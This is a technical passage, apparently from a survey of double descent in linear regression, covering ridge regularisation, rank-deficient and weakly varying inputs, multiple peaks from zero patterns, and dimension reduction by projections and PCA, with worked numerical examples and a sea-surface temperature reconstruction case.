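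Besides random noise, residuals can come from fitting a straight line to a curved relationship or leaving out a relevant input. In the formula of Belkin, Hsu and Xu, the signal in omitted features adds to σ². A model of 200 inputs with noiseless labels would therefore have the same peak as in the example if it omitted further independent inputs that account for 0.25 of the variance in the labels. This agrees with the view, from the neural-network experiments, that label noise stands in for a mismatch between model and data.

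Schaeffer and colleagues tested the account on three real data sets, which cover life expectancy by country, California house prices and the progression of diabetes, and on one synthetic set. Ordinary linear regression gave a sharp spike in test error at the interpolation threshold on all of them, and the smallest nonzero singular value was lowest near the same point. They then removed the conditions one at a time:

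- They set every singular value of the training inputs below a cutoff to zero, and tried several cutoffs.
- They projected the test inputs onto the leading principal directions of the training inputs, so that no test input extended along the weak ones.
- They fitted a linear model to the entire data set and replaced all labels with its predictions, so that a linear model could be exactly right.

The 2023 paper reports that each change prevents double descent on every data set, but the 2024 version of *Double Descent Demystified* reports that only removing the residuals always makes the spike disappear, while the other two changes either shrink or remove it. This is expected, since the result must depend on how many weak directions the cutoff removes. Discarding small singular values is also close to what PCA on the training inputs does, which a later section covers.

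In the 2024 version, Schaeffer and colleagues also tried to enlarge the spike. They changed the training labels so that the residuals pointed along the weakest direction, which left the training error the same but raised the test error by a factor of between ten and a thousand. Moving the test inputs along the weak directions also raised the error drastically. Because they could both suppress and enlarge the spike by acting on the same product, the evidence for the mechanism is strong, at least for linear regression. The experiments are weaker evidence of how often the peak matters in practice, because they used ordinary tables chosen for being easy to obtain.

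The three conditions explain only the spike. With far fewer samples than dimensions, the test error fell on the other data sets but stayed high on the life-expectancy data. The error in that range depends on the missed signal, which depends on whether the few training inputs happen to span the directions that matter for the label.

### Ridge regularisation flattens the peak

Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, show that for equally varying inputs the excess risk of ridge with penalty λ is the average over training sets of a sum with one term for each of the d directions:

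(‖β‖²λ²/d + σ²s²) / (s² + λ)²

Directions that the training inputs do not span have s = 0. Minimising this term over λ gives λ = dσ²/‖β‖², which does not depend on s, so the same penalty is best for every direction and every number of samples. In the example, this penalty is 200 × 0.25/1 = 50. At that value, each term simplifies to σ²/(s² + λ).

Without ridge, fitting a direction with nonzero singular value s adds σ²/s² to the excess risk, while leaving it out adds ‖β‖²/d, here 0.005. Fitting a direction therefore lowers the risk only if s² is above 50, or s above about 7. Least squares fits every direction that has any variation, so a new sample that raises a singular value from 0 to 0.1 increases that direction's contribution to the risk from 0.005 to 25. With λ = 50, the same change lowers the contribution to just under 0.005.

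This also proves that tuned ridge has no peak. Adding a sample never lowers any of the d singular values, and σ²/(s² + λ) never rises when s rises, so the expected test error of optimally tuned ridge never increases with more samples. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues prove this for every n, d and β, not just in the limit of large n and d. It also holds for any fixed penalty above the optimal one. A penalty that is much too small leaves the peak in place. In the simulations in *Random Matrix Theory for Deep Learning*, a tiny penalty still gave a sharp peak at n = d, and one ten thousand times larger mostly flattened it.

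The limiting formula that Hastie and colleagues derived for tuned ridge gives these values for the example:

| Samples n | Minimum-norm least squares | Ridge with λ = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 190 | 5.33 | 0.41 |
| 210 | 5.56 | 0.37 |
| 400 | 0.25 | 0.18 |

Ridge is better everywhere, but the gain is modest away from n = d and more than tenfold close to it. Most of the error at the peak therefore comes from the fitting method, since the same 190 samples are enough to reach an excess risk of 0.41.

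The optimal penalty depends on ‖β‖² and σ², which are unknown in practice. Hastie and colleagues prove that choosing the penalty by leave-one-out cross-validation does just as well in the limit of large n and d. This method predicts each training example from a fit to all the others and picks the penalty with the smallest average error.

Subsampling can also act as a form of ridge regularization. Patil and Du (2023), in *Generalized equivalences between subsampling and ridge regularization*, build on earlier results that the average of minimum-norm fits to many random subsamples, each of a well-chosen size, has the same limiting risk as the best ridge fit to all the data. The person with 190 samples could therefore fit many random subsets and average the fits instead of discarding 90 samples.

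Hastie and colleagues find that when extra coordinates bring extra signal, ridge regression with a tuned penalty has its lowest error near d = n, where the minimum-norm fit does worst. For models that first map the input to a random subspace, Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues prove that a larger subspace never gives a higher expected error, provided each size uses its best penalty.

They also tried tuning the penalty outside linear regression. With 500 random features on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, the tuned penalty removed the peak from the curve of test error against the number of samples. For five-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-100, a tuned penalty on the weights made test error fall almost steadily with width. No single penalty was best at all widths, so removing the peak this way requires retuning the penalty for each model.

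For normal inputs of unequal variance, Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues conjectured but did not prove that the test error of tuned ridge regression never rises with more data. Patil and Du proved it in the limit where the number of samples n and the dimension d grow in proportion, for inputs of general covariance and without assuming that the true relationship is linear. *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (Patil, Du and Tibshirani, 2024) extended the result to some cases where the test data follow a different distribution from the training data.

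Outside these conditions, adding samples can raise the test error of even the best-tuned ridge regression. In a counterexample from Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues, each input has two coordinates, only one of which is nonzero. With probability 0.98 the first coordinate is 1 and the label is 1. Otherwise the second coordinate is 1 and the label is +20 or −20 at random. The expected test error of the best-tuned ridge fit is below 8.157 with one sample and above 8.179 with two. The noisy coordinate needs heavy shrinkage and the clean one needs none, so no single penalty suits a training set that contains both, which requires at least two samples.

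## Redundant and rank-deficient inputs: the peak follows the rank

When inputs vary equally in every direction, the peak occurs where the number of samples n equals the number of coordinates d. The rank r also equals d in this case, so the result doesn't show which of the two determines the peak's position. Redundant inputs make it possible to tell, because they vary in fewer directions than they have coordinates, so r is less than d.

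Suppose each input has 200 coordinates, made up of four identical copies of 50 independent ones, so d = 200 and r = 50. A linear model's prediction depends only on the total weight each base coordinate receives across its four copies. The minimum-norm solution splits this total equally, because equal weights have the smallest sum of squares. That sum is a quarter of what it would be with the 50 base coordinates alone, whatever the totals are, so minimum-norm least squares makes the same predictions in both cases. The earlier formulas therefore apply with 50 in place of 200.

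With the same signal (1) and noise variance (0.25) as before, the excess risk is 0.76 at n = 25, infinite at n = 50, 0.26 at n = 100 and 0.08 at n = 200. With 200 independent coordinates, it would be infinite at n = 200.

The same holds for any inputs that vary in only r directions. The minimum-norm solution has no weight along the other directions, and new inputs from the same source have no component along them either, so only the r directions affect test error.

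### An experiment with redundant features

In an appendix to *Phenomenology of Double Descent in Finite-Width Neural Networks* (2022), Singh, Lucchi and colleagues tested this with linear regression. For every base feature they added q redundant ones, each a linear combination of the base features. They plotted test loss against the total number of features, with the number of samples n fixed. Only one feature in every q + 1 was independent, and the peak moved from n features to n(q + 1). With 100 samples, the peak would be at 100 features with no redundant features, at 200 when q = 1 and at 400 when q = 3.

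They attribute the peak to the rank of the inputs. When the total number of features reaches n(q + 1), n of them are independent, and the smallest nonzero singular value of the inputs is close to zero.

Whether removing redundant features moves the peak depends on the axis. If the inputs have 200 coordinates and rank 50, deleting 150 redundant coordinates lowers d to 50 but leaves r at 50, so the peak on the sample axis stays at n = 50. On the feature axis, the same deletion moves the peak from n(q + 1) back to n.

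In *The Zero Pattern of a Design Matrix Drives Multiple Descent*, Huang, Ye and colleagues derive the matching result for coordinates that never vary, such as a pixel that is black in every image. If only a fraction θ of the coordinates vary, and those vary equally, the peak is at d = n/θ. With θ = 1/4 the peak is at d = 4n, as it is with three redundant features for each base feature.

### Stretching the inputs does not move the peak

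Most real inputs vary a lot in some directions and a little in others, without any exact redundancy, so their covariance matrix Σ has full rank. For exact least squares with more samples than coordinates, the shape of Σ has no effect on the excess risk, so the peak does not move towards the number of strong directions.

To see this, write each input as x = Σ^(1/2) z. Here z has d independent coordinates with variance 1, and the matrix Σ^(1/2) stretches z so that the inputs have covariance Σ. If Z is the table of the n training values of z, the training inputs are X = ZΣ^(1/2). Label noise gives the fitted weights an error with covariance σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹, and Σ converts errors in the weights into errors in the predictions. Writing tr for the sum of the diagonal entries of a matrix, the excess risk for a given training set is

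σ² · tr[Σ (XᵀX)⁻¹] = σ² · tr[Σ · Σ^(−1/2) (ZᵀZ)⁻¹ Σ^(−1/2)]
= σ² · tr[(ZᵀZ)⁻¹]

The covariance of the inputs cancels out of the prediction error. If one coordinate has a tenth of the spread of another, the data determine its weight ten times less precisely, but new inputs also vary a tenth as much along it, so it adds the same error.

For normal inputs, *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration* (2026) gives the average as σ²d/(n − d − 1) for every full-rank covariance, the same as for equally varying inputs. Hastie and colleagues include a version without normality, in the limit where n and d grow in proportion, provided the variance in every direction stays above some positive constant. According to *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares* (2019), the limiting value is also a lower bound for other input distributions, and normal inputs are close to the easiest case.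 So with d linearly independent coordinates, the error grows without limit as n falls towards d, whatever the input distribution.

With fewer samples than coordinates, the covariance affects the error because it changes which exact fit has the smallest norm. But the noise term differs from its value for inputs that vary equally in every direction by at most a factor of the largest variance divided by the smallest. That factor is finite, so the error also diverges as n rises towards d.

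Several common ways of preparing data leave the peak at n = d because they don't reduce the rank of the inputs. Changing units rescales the coordinates, whitening rotates the inputs to their principal directions and rescales each to variance 1, and PCA that keeps all d components only rotates the inputs.

### Weak directions act like ridge regularisation

Inputs with 50 strong directions and 150 directions of exactly zero variance give a peak at n = 50. If those 150 directions instead have a tiny positive variance, the peak is at n = 200. What happens at n = 50 in the second case?

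Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, show that the weak directions act on the strong ones like a ridge penalty. When the number of weak directions is large compared with n, the training inputs' components in those directions are nearly at right angles to each other. The fit can then absorb the noise in one input's label by putting weight along that input's weak component, instead of distorting the weights along the strong directions. The implied penalty λ is the sum of the variances along the weak directions.

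Suppose the 50 strong directions have variance 1 and carry all the signal, and the other 150 have variance 0.01. The implied penalty is 150 × 0.01 = 1.5. The table compares these inputs with inputs of exact rank 50, again with a signal of 1 and σ² = 0.25. The right-hand values below 200 samples are approximate because they come from the limiting theory for inputs of unequal variance.

| Samples n | Excess risk, exact rank 50 | Excess risk, 150 weak directions |
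|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| 50 | infinite | 0.74 |
| 100 | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| 150 | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| 200 | 0.08 | infinite |
| 210 | 0.08 | 5.56 |
| 400 | 0.04 | 0.25 |

At n = 50, the weak directions reduce the error from infinity to 0.74. Using only the 50 strong directions with an explicit ridge penalty of 1.5 would give about 0.69, so treating the weak directions as a ridge penalty is a fairly good approximation even with only three of them per sample.

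As n grows, there are eventually too few weak directions to give every input a nearly private component. This is the case with 190 samples, where the fit needs some directions that are barely present in the training data, and these weak directions cause the peak. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin prove that the weak part of the inputs acts evenly on all samples, as a ridge penalty does, only if its effective rank is at least proportional to n. Bartlett and colleagues reach a related conclusion about the minimum-norm solution. Unless the variance outside the k strongest directions is spread over many more than n directions, the noise term is at least a constant times σ²k/n (or a constant times σ² when k exceeds n).

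These inputs have an effective rank of 51.5, since their total variance is 51.5 and the largest variance in any direction is 1, but the peak is at n = 200. When the effective rank is low, something may happen near n = 50, but the position of the divergence depends on the full rank.

The excess risk near n = 50 depends on the size of the weak variance. If that variance is one-millionth instead of one-hundredth, the implied penalty nearly vanishes and the excess risk at n = 50 rises to about 72. The curve then has a tall peak at 50 and an infinite one at 200. The peak at 200 disappears only when the weak variance is exactly zero or the software rounds it to zero. Mel and Ganguli found the same pattern in 2021, according to the survey of earlier work in *The Zero Pattern of a Design Matrix Drives Multiple Descent*, showing that ridge regression can have one peak for each of several widely separated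 scales of variance.

Reducing the dimension by deleting the 150 weak directions lowers the rank and moves the peak from n = 200 to n = 50. This greatly lowers test error at n = 210, as the table shows, but greatly raises it at n = 50, because the weak directions were acting as regularisation.

### A recurrent network with nearly low-rank features

Moakher, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization in Representation Models via Random Matrix Theory*, found a model whose features are so close to low rank that the peak does not appear. The model, a linear echo state network, reads a sequence of T numbers one at a time and updates the state of its H units after each, using fixed random connections. Training adjusts only the final layer, which predicts the target from the last state by ridge regression, so the H units are a fixed set of features.

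When n and H are both large, noise contributes σ²α/(1 − α) to the test error. If n is larger than r, the rank of the features, then α approaches r/n as the ridge penalty shrinks to zero. The noise contribution becomes σ²r/(n − r), which diverges as n approaches r. With full-rank inputs and no recurrence, r equals T, so the peak is at n = T.

In the recurrent network, the influence of an input shrinks geometrically with its age. If its variance in the final state halved at every step, an input from 40 steps back would have about a trillionth of the variance of the latest one. Those old inputs still count towards the rank in exact arithmetic, but they hardly matter in a numerical computation with a small penalty, so r is effectively the number of recent steps whose inputs still noticeably affect the final state.

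Moakher and colleagues compared this network with random projections of the same inputs, plotting test error against H/n. The error peaked clearly near H = n for the random projections but had no peak for the recurrent network. Units beyond the length of the network's memory add hardly any new directions, so r stops growing well before it reaches n.

The absence of a peak therefore depends on rounding or a small penalty, as well as on the choice of axis. Reducing the number of samples n to the length of the network's memory would bring n to the effective rank r. Any peak there would probably be low, because the variances fall steadily with no gap between strong and weak directions, so there is always a slightly weaker direction to absorb some of the noise.

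The low rank also has a drawback. Moakher and colleagues prove that the network is equivalent to ridge regression on inputs weighted towards the recent past. The network outperformed ordinary ridge regression when samples were few and the target depended mostly on recent inputs. With more data, ordinary ridge regression did better, because the network had discarded long-range information that the extra samples would have made useful.

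### Several peaks when samples vary along different directions

So far every training sample has come from the same distribution, but pooled data often come from several. For example, one hospital may record measurements that another leaves at a constant value, or generated images may be less varied than the real ones mixed with them. Huang, Ye and colleagues study least squares on such data, with a ridge penalty that shrinks to zero. Each sample may have its own covariance, but all the covariances share the same principal directions, and some have zero variance along some of those directions.

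One training set can produce several peaks. In the simplest case, half of the samples vary only along 50 directions and the other half only along 100 other directions. The fit then splits into two unrelated regressions with n/2 samples each. The first regression's error peaks when n/2 = 50 and the second's when n/2 = 100, so the test error peaks at n = 100 and n = 200. It does not peak at n = 150, although the pooled data have rank 150.

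When the groups share some directions, one needs a general rule. Picture a table with a row for each sample and a column for each direction, holding the variance of that sample along that direction. The positions of the peaks depend on where the zeros are in this table and not on the sizes of the other entries. Huang, Ye and colleagues find the peaks by trying to assign each direction its own sample, one that varies along it:

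1. Find the largest possible assignment. A direction that some largest assignment leaves without a sample is one where the fit may miss part of the signal.
2. Set those directions aside, together with every sample that varies along any of them.
3. Look at what remains. A peak occurs if some set of directions has only as many samples varying along it as it has directions, with none to spare.

When the inputs vary in every direction, any sample can provide information about any direction, so the last condition holds only when the number of samples n equals the input dimension d, which is where the ordinary peak occurs.

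Suppose there are 200 coordinates and two equal groups of samples. Along 90 directions only the first group varies, along 30 only the second group varies, and along 20 both do. No sample varies along the remaining 60. The rule gives peaks at n = 100 and n = 180:

- At n = 100 each group has 50 samples. The first group has too few even for its own 90 directions, so it cannot help with the 20 shared ones. The second group therefore has exactly 50 samples for 30 + 20 directions.
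- At n = 180 each group has 90 samples. The second group has plenty for its 50 directions, including the shared ones. The first group has exactly 90 samples for its own 90 directions.

The pooled data have rank 140, and again there is no peak at n = 140. If the second group varies along more than 70 directions of its own, the two peaks merge into one. With 80, for example, the pooled rank is 190 and the peak is at n = 190, so its position again follows the pooled rank.

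Huang, Ye and colleagues checked this by simulation. They fixed the directions unique to the first group at 45 per cent of the coordinates and the shared directions at 10 per cent, then varied the number unique to the second group. The curves had two separate peaks, which merged as the rule predicted. The curves barely changed when they replaced normally distributed inputs with ones that have many more extreme values, a case the theorem does not cover.

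### Full-rank groups keep a single peak

Huang, Ye and colleagues prove that if every sample's covariance has full rank and the covariances share their principal directions, test error has only one peak, at n = d, however much the variances differ from sample to sample. Full rank means that each sample varies along every direction, so the table of variances contains no zeros.

They only conjecture this for full-rank covariances with different principal directions. They support the conjecture partly with a simulation of three groups of 50 samples. In each group, half of the directions had variance 1 and half had 0.1, and they rotated the second and third groups by 15 and 30 degrees relative to the first. The only peak was at d = 150, the total number of samples.

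Variances in real data are rarely exactly zero, so further simulations replaced the zeros with small positive variances. The extra peaks remained when these variances were very small and became less pronounced as the variances grew. Similarly, in the earlier example, the error at n = 50 rose from 0.74 to about 72 as the weak variance shrank. No theory yet covers several groups with small variances instead of zeros.

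### Augmented and generated data

Data augmentation is a common way to create this kind of zero pattern. It adds altered copies of each sample to the training set. Copies of one sample are not independent, because they share whatever the alteration leaves unchanged.

Huang, Ye and colleagues started with 100 samples of independent normal coordinates and made five copies of each, for 500 rows in total. In each copy, they randomly shuffled the coordinates within blocks of two or three. The true weights were all equal, so shuffling did not change the noiseless label, and each copy received fresh label noise. The original 100 samples gave a single peak at d = 100, while the augmented data gave additional peaks with both block sizes.

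The likely reason is that shuffling a block leaves its average unchanged. The five copies are therefore identical along the d/2 directions that represent the averages of blocks of two, so the data contain only 100 different values per direction. The copies differ along the other d/2 directions, which represent differences within blocks. If the rule for zeros carries over to this design, the peaks should be at d = 200, where the number of average directions equals the 100 original samples, and at d = 800, where the number of difference directions equals the other 400 rows. For blocks of three, the peaks should be at d = 300 and d = 600. There should be no peak at d = 500, even though the training set has 500 rows.

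The theorem does not strictly apply, because shuffled copies of a normal input are not jointly normal. The experiment also relied on fresh label noise, which made the extra peak clearer than reusing the original label would have.

Their other test used real measurements of 20,531 genes in 9,920 tissue samples from the Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection of tumour data. They trained a generative network on these and used it to create another 9,920 samples. The generator's last hidden layer has 1,024 units, so the generated samples vary in at most 1,024 directions. Nearly all of their variance lies in about 500 directions, whereas 2,000 directions hold only about 90 per cent of the variance in the real data.

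The researchers then reduced the inputs to the 6,144 leading principal components of the real data and simulated the labels from equal weights plus noise. They drew 60 training sets of each of various sizes from the pooled samples. The average test error had two distinct peaks.

Reducing the inputs was part of the experiment's design, and it brought a predicted peak within range. Under the rule for two groups of equal size, one peak occurs where the number of real samples equals the number of directions in which only the real data vary. With all 20,531 genes, there would be about 19,500 such directions but only 9,920 real samples, so the experiment could not have reached that peak. With 6,144 components, there are about 5,100 such directions, so a training set of roughly 10,200, half of it real, reaches the predicted peak. The other peak should occur at or below about 2,000 samples, where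 the number of generated samples equals the number of directions in which they vary. These positions are approximate because the real and generated data do not have exactly the same principal directions.

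## Fixed projections: the peak moves to the number of dimensions kept

In the previous section's example, deleting the 150 weak directions moved the peak from n = 200 to n = 50. Other fixed reductions keep an arbitrary subset of the coordinates, multiply the inputs by a random matrix, or project them onto principal components of the true covariance or of a separate unlabelled sample. All of these reductions put the peak at n = k, where k is the number of dimensions kept, provided the reduced inputs vary in all k dimensions. Whether the error also falls depends on how much signal the reduction discards.

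### Discarded signal acts as noise

In the earlier example, the inputs have d = 200 independent normal coordinates of equal variance, the signal ‖β‖² is 1 and the noise variance σ² is 0.25. If we keep only k = 50 coordinates, each label is the sum of three parts: a weighted sum of the 50 kept coordinates, a weighted sum of the 150 discarded ones, and the noise ε. The discarded coordinates are independent of the kept ones, so the reduced inputs don't help predict the second part, and it acts as additional noise in a regression on them.

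Let B be the sum of the squared true weights on the discarded coordinates. The theorem of Belkin and colleagues in *Two Models of Double Descent for Weak Features* gives the expected excess risk for any choice of k coordinates made without looking at the data:

- more samples than kept dimensions (n > k + 1): B + (σ² + B) · k/(n − k − 1)
- fewer samples than kept dimensions (n < k − 1): B + (‖β‖² − B) · (1 − n/k) + (σ² + B) · n/(k − n − 1)

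These are the formulas for unreduced inputs with three substitutions: k for d, σ² + B for σ², and the kept signal for ‖β‖². The leading B is the error from ignoring the discarded coordinates on new inputs, and no amount of data removes it. The risk is infinite when n is k − 1, k or k + 1. Breiman and Freedman worked out the case with at least as many samples as kept dimensions in 1983, but they did not analyze the other side of the peak.

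If the signal is spread evenly over the 200 coordinates, keeping 50 of them discards three quarters of it, so B = 0.75. If all the signal lies in the kept coordinates, B = 0. The table gives the excess risk in both cases and without dimension reduction.

| Samples n | No reduction | k = 50, signal spread evenly | k = 50, all signal kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.91 | 1.92 | 0.76 |
| 50 | 0.83 | infinite | infinite |
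| 100 | 0.75 | 1.77 | 0.26 |
| 190 | 5.33 | 1.11 | 0.09 |
| 200 | infinite | 1.09 | 0.08 |
| 400 | 0.25 | 0.89 | 0.04 |

The peak is at n = 50 in both reduced columns, but the errors differ widely. At n = 100 with evenly spread signal, the excess risk is 0.75 + 50/49, or about 1.77, more than twice the 0.75 without reduction. With all the signal in the kept dimensions, it is about 0.26. To match the risk without reduction at n = 100, the 50 kept dimensions must hold about 75 per cent of the signal.

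When the signal is spread evenly, reducing the dimension helps only from 160 to 250 samples, where the unreduced fit is close to its own peak. Even there, the reduced model is worse than always predicting zero, which has an excess risk of 1. It beats that prediction only with more than 251 samples.

Omitted features can cause a peak even when the labels have no noise. With σ² = 0 and evenly spread signal, keeping 50 coordinates gives an excess risk at n = 60 of 0.75 + 0.75 × 50/9, or about 4.9, compared with 0.70 when all coordinates are kept. Belkin and colleagues studied a second model, which fits noiseless functions on a circle using a random subset of waves, and found that its error also becomes very large when the number of waves is near the number of samples.

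### Other fixed maps

Rotating normal inputs with equal variance in every direction doesn't change their distribution, so keeping 50 random perpendicular directions gives the same expected error as keeping 50 coordinates when the signal is spread evenly across the coordinates.

For normal inputs with correlated coordinates, the kept dimensions partly predict the discarded ones. B is then the variance left unexplained by the best linear prediction from the kept dimensions, and the formula for n > k + 1 still holds. The covariance of the reduced inputs cancels out, as it did for unreduced inputs, so the peak is still at n = k.

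Projecting the inputs onto principal components estimated from a separate unlabelled sample also puts the peak at n = k. The estimated directions are slightly wrong, which usually raises B a little.

If k is larger than the rank of the inputs, the peak stays at the rank instead of moving to k. For example, if the inputs have 200 coordinates and rank 50, a random projection to 100 dimensions leaves their rank at 50, and the peak stays at n = 50.

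### Plotting error against the number of dimensions kept

If the number of samples n is fixed and k varies, the peak is at k = n. With n = 100 and randomly chosen coordinates, the excess risk in the example is 1.00 with no coordinates, 1.77 with 50, infinite with 100, 1.52 with 150 and 0.75 with all 200. Going from 200 coordinates to 150 discards only a quarter of the signal but doubles the excess risk, because it brings the model closer to the peak.

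This curve has no first descent. Belkin and colleagues point out that when d exceeds n + 1 and the coordinates are chosen at random, the error rises from k = 0 all the way to the peak. Each new coordinate explains too little of the label to offset the error added by estimating its weight. Keeping every coordinate beats any k up to n if the signal-to-noise ratio is above d/(d − n − 1). With 100 samples this threshold is about 2, below the example's ratio of 4. With 190 samples it is about 22, so keeping no coordinates is better than keeping all 200.

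Unlike the earlier calculation that varied d, this one keeps the true relationship between inputs and labels the same and changes only the model.

### Components taken from the true covariance

Practitioners rarely choose coordinates at random and usually keep the directions of greatest variance. Xu and Hsu (2019), in *On the number of variables to use in principal component regression*, analysed this choice for a known covariance matrix Σ by fitting minimum-norm least squares on the first k principal components of Σ.

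Their inputs are normal, with fewer samples than dimensions, and the variance along the jth component is 1/j^a, so a larger a means faster decay. They let n, k and d grow in fixed proportions. PCA ranks components by variance, not by relevance to the label, so an unlucky set of true weights could put all the signal in the discarded components. To avoid this, they average over random true weights that have the same typical size for every component. On average, the signal in each component then equals its variance.

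Without label noise and with k below n, the limiting test error is

(total variance of the discarded components) × n/(n − k)

The first factor falls as k grows and the second rises, so the error follows the classical U-shaped curve. As before, the discarded components act as noise that the fit amplifies, so the error diverges as k approaches n. Beyond k = n, the error falls again.

Xu and Hsu plotted the curves for n = 300 and d = 1,000. With a = 1, always predicting zero has an error of about 7.5. By their formulas, the best model below the threshold keeps about 87 components and has an error of about 3.4. With 290 components the error is about 37, and with all 1,000 it is about 2.1. In simulations at n = 300, the error was already very close to the limiting curve.

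Xu and Hsu prove that when there is no noise, the model with all d components has a lower limiting error than any model with k < n, for every decay rate a > 0. The best model therefore interpolates. In this setting, using PCA to get below the threshold avoids the peak but produces a worse model than doing no reduction.

Label noise changes this, and the decay rate determines how much:

- If the variances decay slowly (a < 1), the total signal grows with d and swamps any fixed amount of noise, so an interpolating model is still best.
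- If they decay quickly (a > 1), the signal in all but the first few components becomes negligible compared with the noise. The best model has far fewer components than samples.
- At a = 1 the answer depends on the noise level. For n = 300 and d = 1,000, their formulas give a test error of about 3.8 with all components and at best 4.8 with k < n when σ² = 1. When σ² = 5, the figures are 10.7 and 9.4.

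In all of these cases the peak remains at k = n, though the decay rate affects which side of it has the lower error.

Xu and Hsu suggest estimating Σ in practice from a large set of unlabelled inputs, but their theory assumes the estimate is exact. They left open the case of ordinary PCR, in which the components come from the training inputs. They expected the advantage of interpolating models to carry over to it, but the next section shows that the peak does not.

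### Random projections and degrees of freedom

A random projection mixes all d coordinates into k new ones using random weights, so it doesn't require knowing Σ. In *High-dimensional analysis of double descent for linear regression with random projections*, Bach (2023) derived the error of minimum-norm least squares on the projected inputs when n, d and k are all large. His analysis allows the variance of the inputs to differ across directions and treats the true weights as fixed rather than random.

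The analysis rests on degrees of freedom, a count of directions that gives partial credit to weak ones. If the inputs have variance v₁, v₂, …, v_d along their principal directions, the degrees of freedom at level c are

v₁/(v₁ + c) + v₂/(v₂ + c) + … + v_d/(v_d + c)

A direction adds nearly 1 to the sum if its variance is far above c, and nearly 0 if its variance is far below c. At c = 0 the sum equals the rank. For a projection to k dimensions, let c_k be the value of c at which the sum equals k. Keeping fewer dimensions makes c_k larger.

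The projection then loses a fraction c_k/(v + c_k) of the signal along a direction with variance v. So it acts much like a ridge penalty of size c_k, keeping most of the signal in strong directions and losing most of it in weak ones, even though the random matrix was drawn without any information about which is which. Let M_k be the total signal lost in this way. For k below n, Bach's result is

excess risk ≈ M_k + (σ² + M_k) · k/(n − k)

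This formula has the same form as the one for dropping coordinates, with M_k as the discarded signal. The peak is at n = k because of the n − k in the denominator. The covariance of the inputs enters only through M_k, so it changes the height of the curve but not the position of the peak.

With 200 directions of equal variance and k = 50, the equation 200/(1 + c) = 50 gives c = 3, so the projection loses 3/4 of the signal, as before. The inputs of the previous section have 50 strong directions of variance 1, which carry all the signal, and 150 weak ones of variance 0.01. For these inputs, c is about 0.18, and a random projection to 50 dimensions loses only about 16 per cent of the signal. The excess risk is about 0.56 at n = 100 and about 0.28 at n = 210, compared with 0.47 and 5.56 without a projection. Keeping exactly the 50 strong directions gives 0.26 and 0.08, but requires knowing which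 they are.

When k is above n, and d is also above n, the formula becomes

excess risk ≈ (excess risk of the minimum-norm fit to the unprojected inputs) + (σ² + M_n) · n/(k − n)

The second term accounts for all of the second descent. It always shrinks as k grows, so Bach advises taking k as large as possible once k exceeds n. As k becomes very large, the fit approaches the minimum-norm fit to the original inputs, which one can compute directly. A random projection to more than n dimensions is therefore never worth doing for accuracy.

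The extra term can be large. In the example with equally varying inputs and n = 100, multiplying the 200 coordinates by a random 200 by 200 matrix discards no information, because the matrix can be inverted. But it raises the excess risk from 0.75 to about 1.5. The matrix stretches some directions and shrinks others, so the fit with the smallest sum of squared weights on the new coordinates no longer has the smallest sum on the old ones. This does not happen with fewer dimensions than samples, because there is only one best fit.

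Bach tested the formulas with n = 200 and d = 400, using projection matrices of random +1s and −1s. The error peaked at k = 200, and the theory closely matched the average over repeated runs. With variances proportional to 1/j, the part of the error due to lost signal was U-shaped for k below 200. With equal variances it only rose, so double descent needs some directions to have larger variances than others. The match for the 1/j variances is encouraging because they don't satisfy the assumptions of the proof.

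### Reconstructing ocean temperatures from a few sensors

The same peak appears when engineers estimate the state of a large system from a few measurements. A reduced-order model describes such a system by the strengths of a few patterns, called modes, usually found by applying PCA or a similar method to past data. Klishin, Kutz and Manohar (2026), in *Origins and mitigation of double descent in reduced order modeling*, studied this for weekly maps of sea-surface temperature from 1989 to 2023, each with 44,219 points. They computed k = 100 modes from 1,381 maps, then tried to reconstruct 346 other maps from the temperatures at up to 200 points.

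For any one map, this is a linear regression whose unknown weights are the strengths of the 100 modes. Each sensor reading is one sample, and its inputs are the values of the modes at the sensor's location. The modes come from other maps, so they are a fixed reduction that doesn't depend on the readings. Once the modes have been computed, the number of past maps has no further effect on the peak.

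With well-placed sensors and plain least squares, the error peaked at about 100 sensors, where the number of readings equals the number of modes. The typical error there was about ten times the normal variation in the data, so an estimate of zero would have been far more accurate. Klishin and colleagues describe the peak as an unwanted signal entering an amplifier. The unwanted signal is anything in the readings that the 100 modes cannot represent, either measurement noise or the weaker modes that the reduction dropped. The amplifier is a near-zero singular value of the table of mode values at the sensor locations. Without noise or dropped modes, 100 sensors were enough for an exact reconstruction. In the formulas above, discarded signal and label noise likewise add up, and a weak direction magnifies both.

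With randomly placed sensors, the error was larger and rose earlier. It jumped to about ten times the normal variation at the 24th sensor and climbed to more than a hundred times at 100 sensors. Klishin and colleagues traced the first jump to a single location where all 100 modes have values close to zero. The reading there was almost pure noise, and matching it exactly with such small inputs required very large weights. The jump did not occur without measurement noise. In the idealised theory, no single sample has this effect, because normally distributed inputs in many dimensions all have about the same length. So with real data, the main peak is at k, but bad samples can cause earlier peaks.

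They tried 16 combinations of sensor placement, noise, presence of the dropped modes and fitting method. A ridge-type penalty, which shrinks modes more if they varied less in the past, removed the peak even with randomly placed sensors. The penalty's strength only had to be of the right order of magnitude. When it was much too weak, the peak came back, and when it was too strong, the curve had no peak but was higher everywhere.

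Without a penalty, one can get away from the peak by adding sensors beyond 100, since every extra reading strengthens the weak directions, or by using fewer. The error had a local minimum at about 80 sensors, so dropping 20 of 100 measurements can improve the estimate. This happens for the same reason that 100 samples gave a lower error than 190 in the regression example.

Klishin and colleagues then varied the number of modes in a simulation of a wave described by the nonlinear Schrödinger equation. They kept 3, 6 or 9 modes for one term of the equation and evaluated that term at a few points. With randomly chosen points and no penalty, the reconstruction error had a pronounced peak where the number of points equalled the number of modes, for all three sizes, so the peak moved with k within a single system. With well-chosen points, there was no peak with 3 modes, a peak at 6 points with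 6 modes, and only a slow decline with 9. Adding a little noise made the peak clearer.

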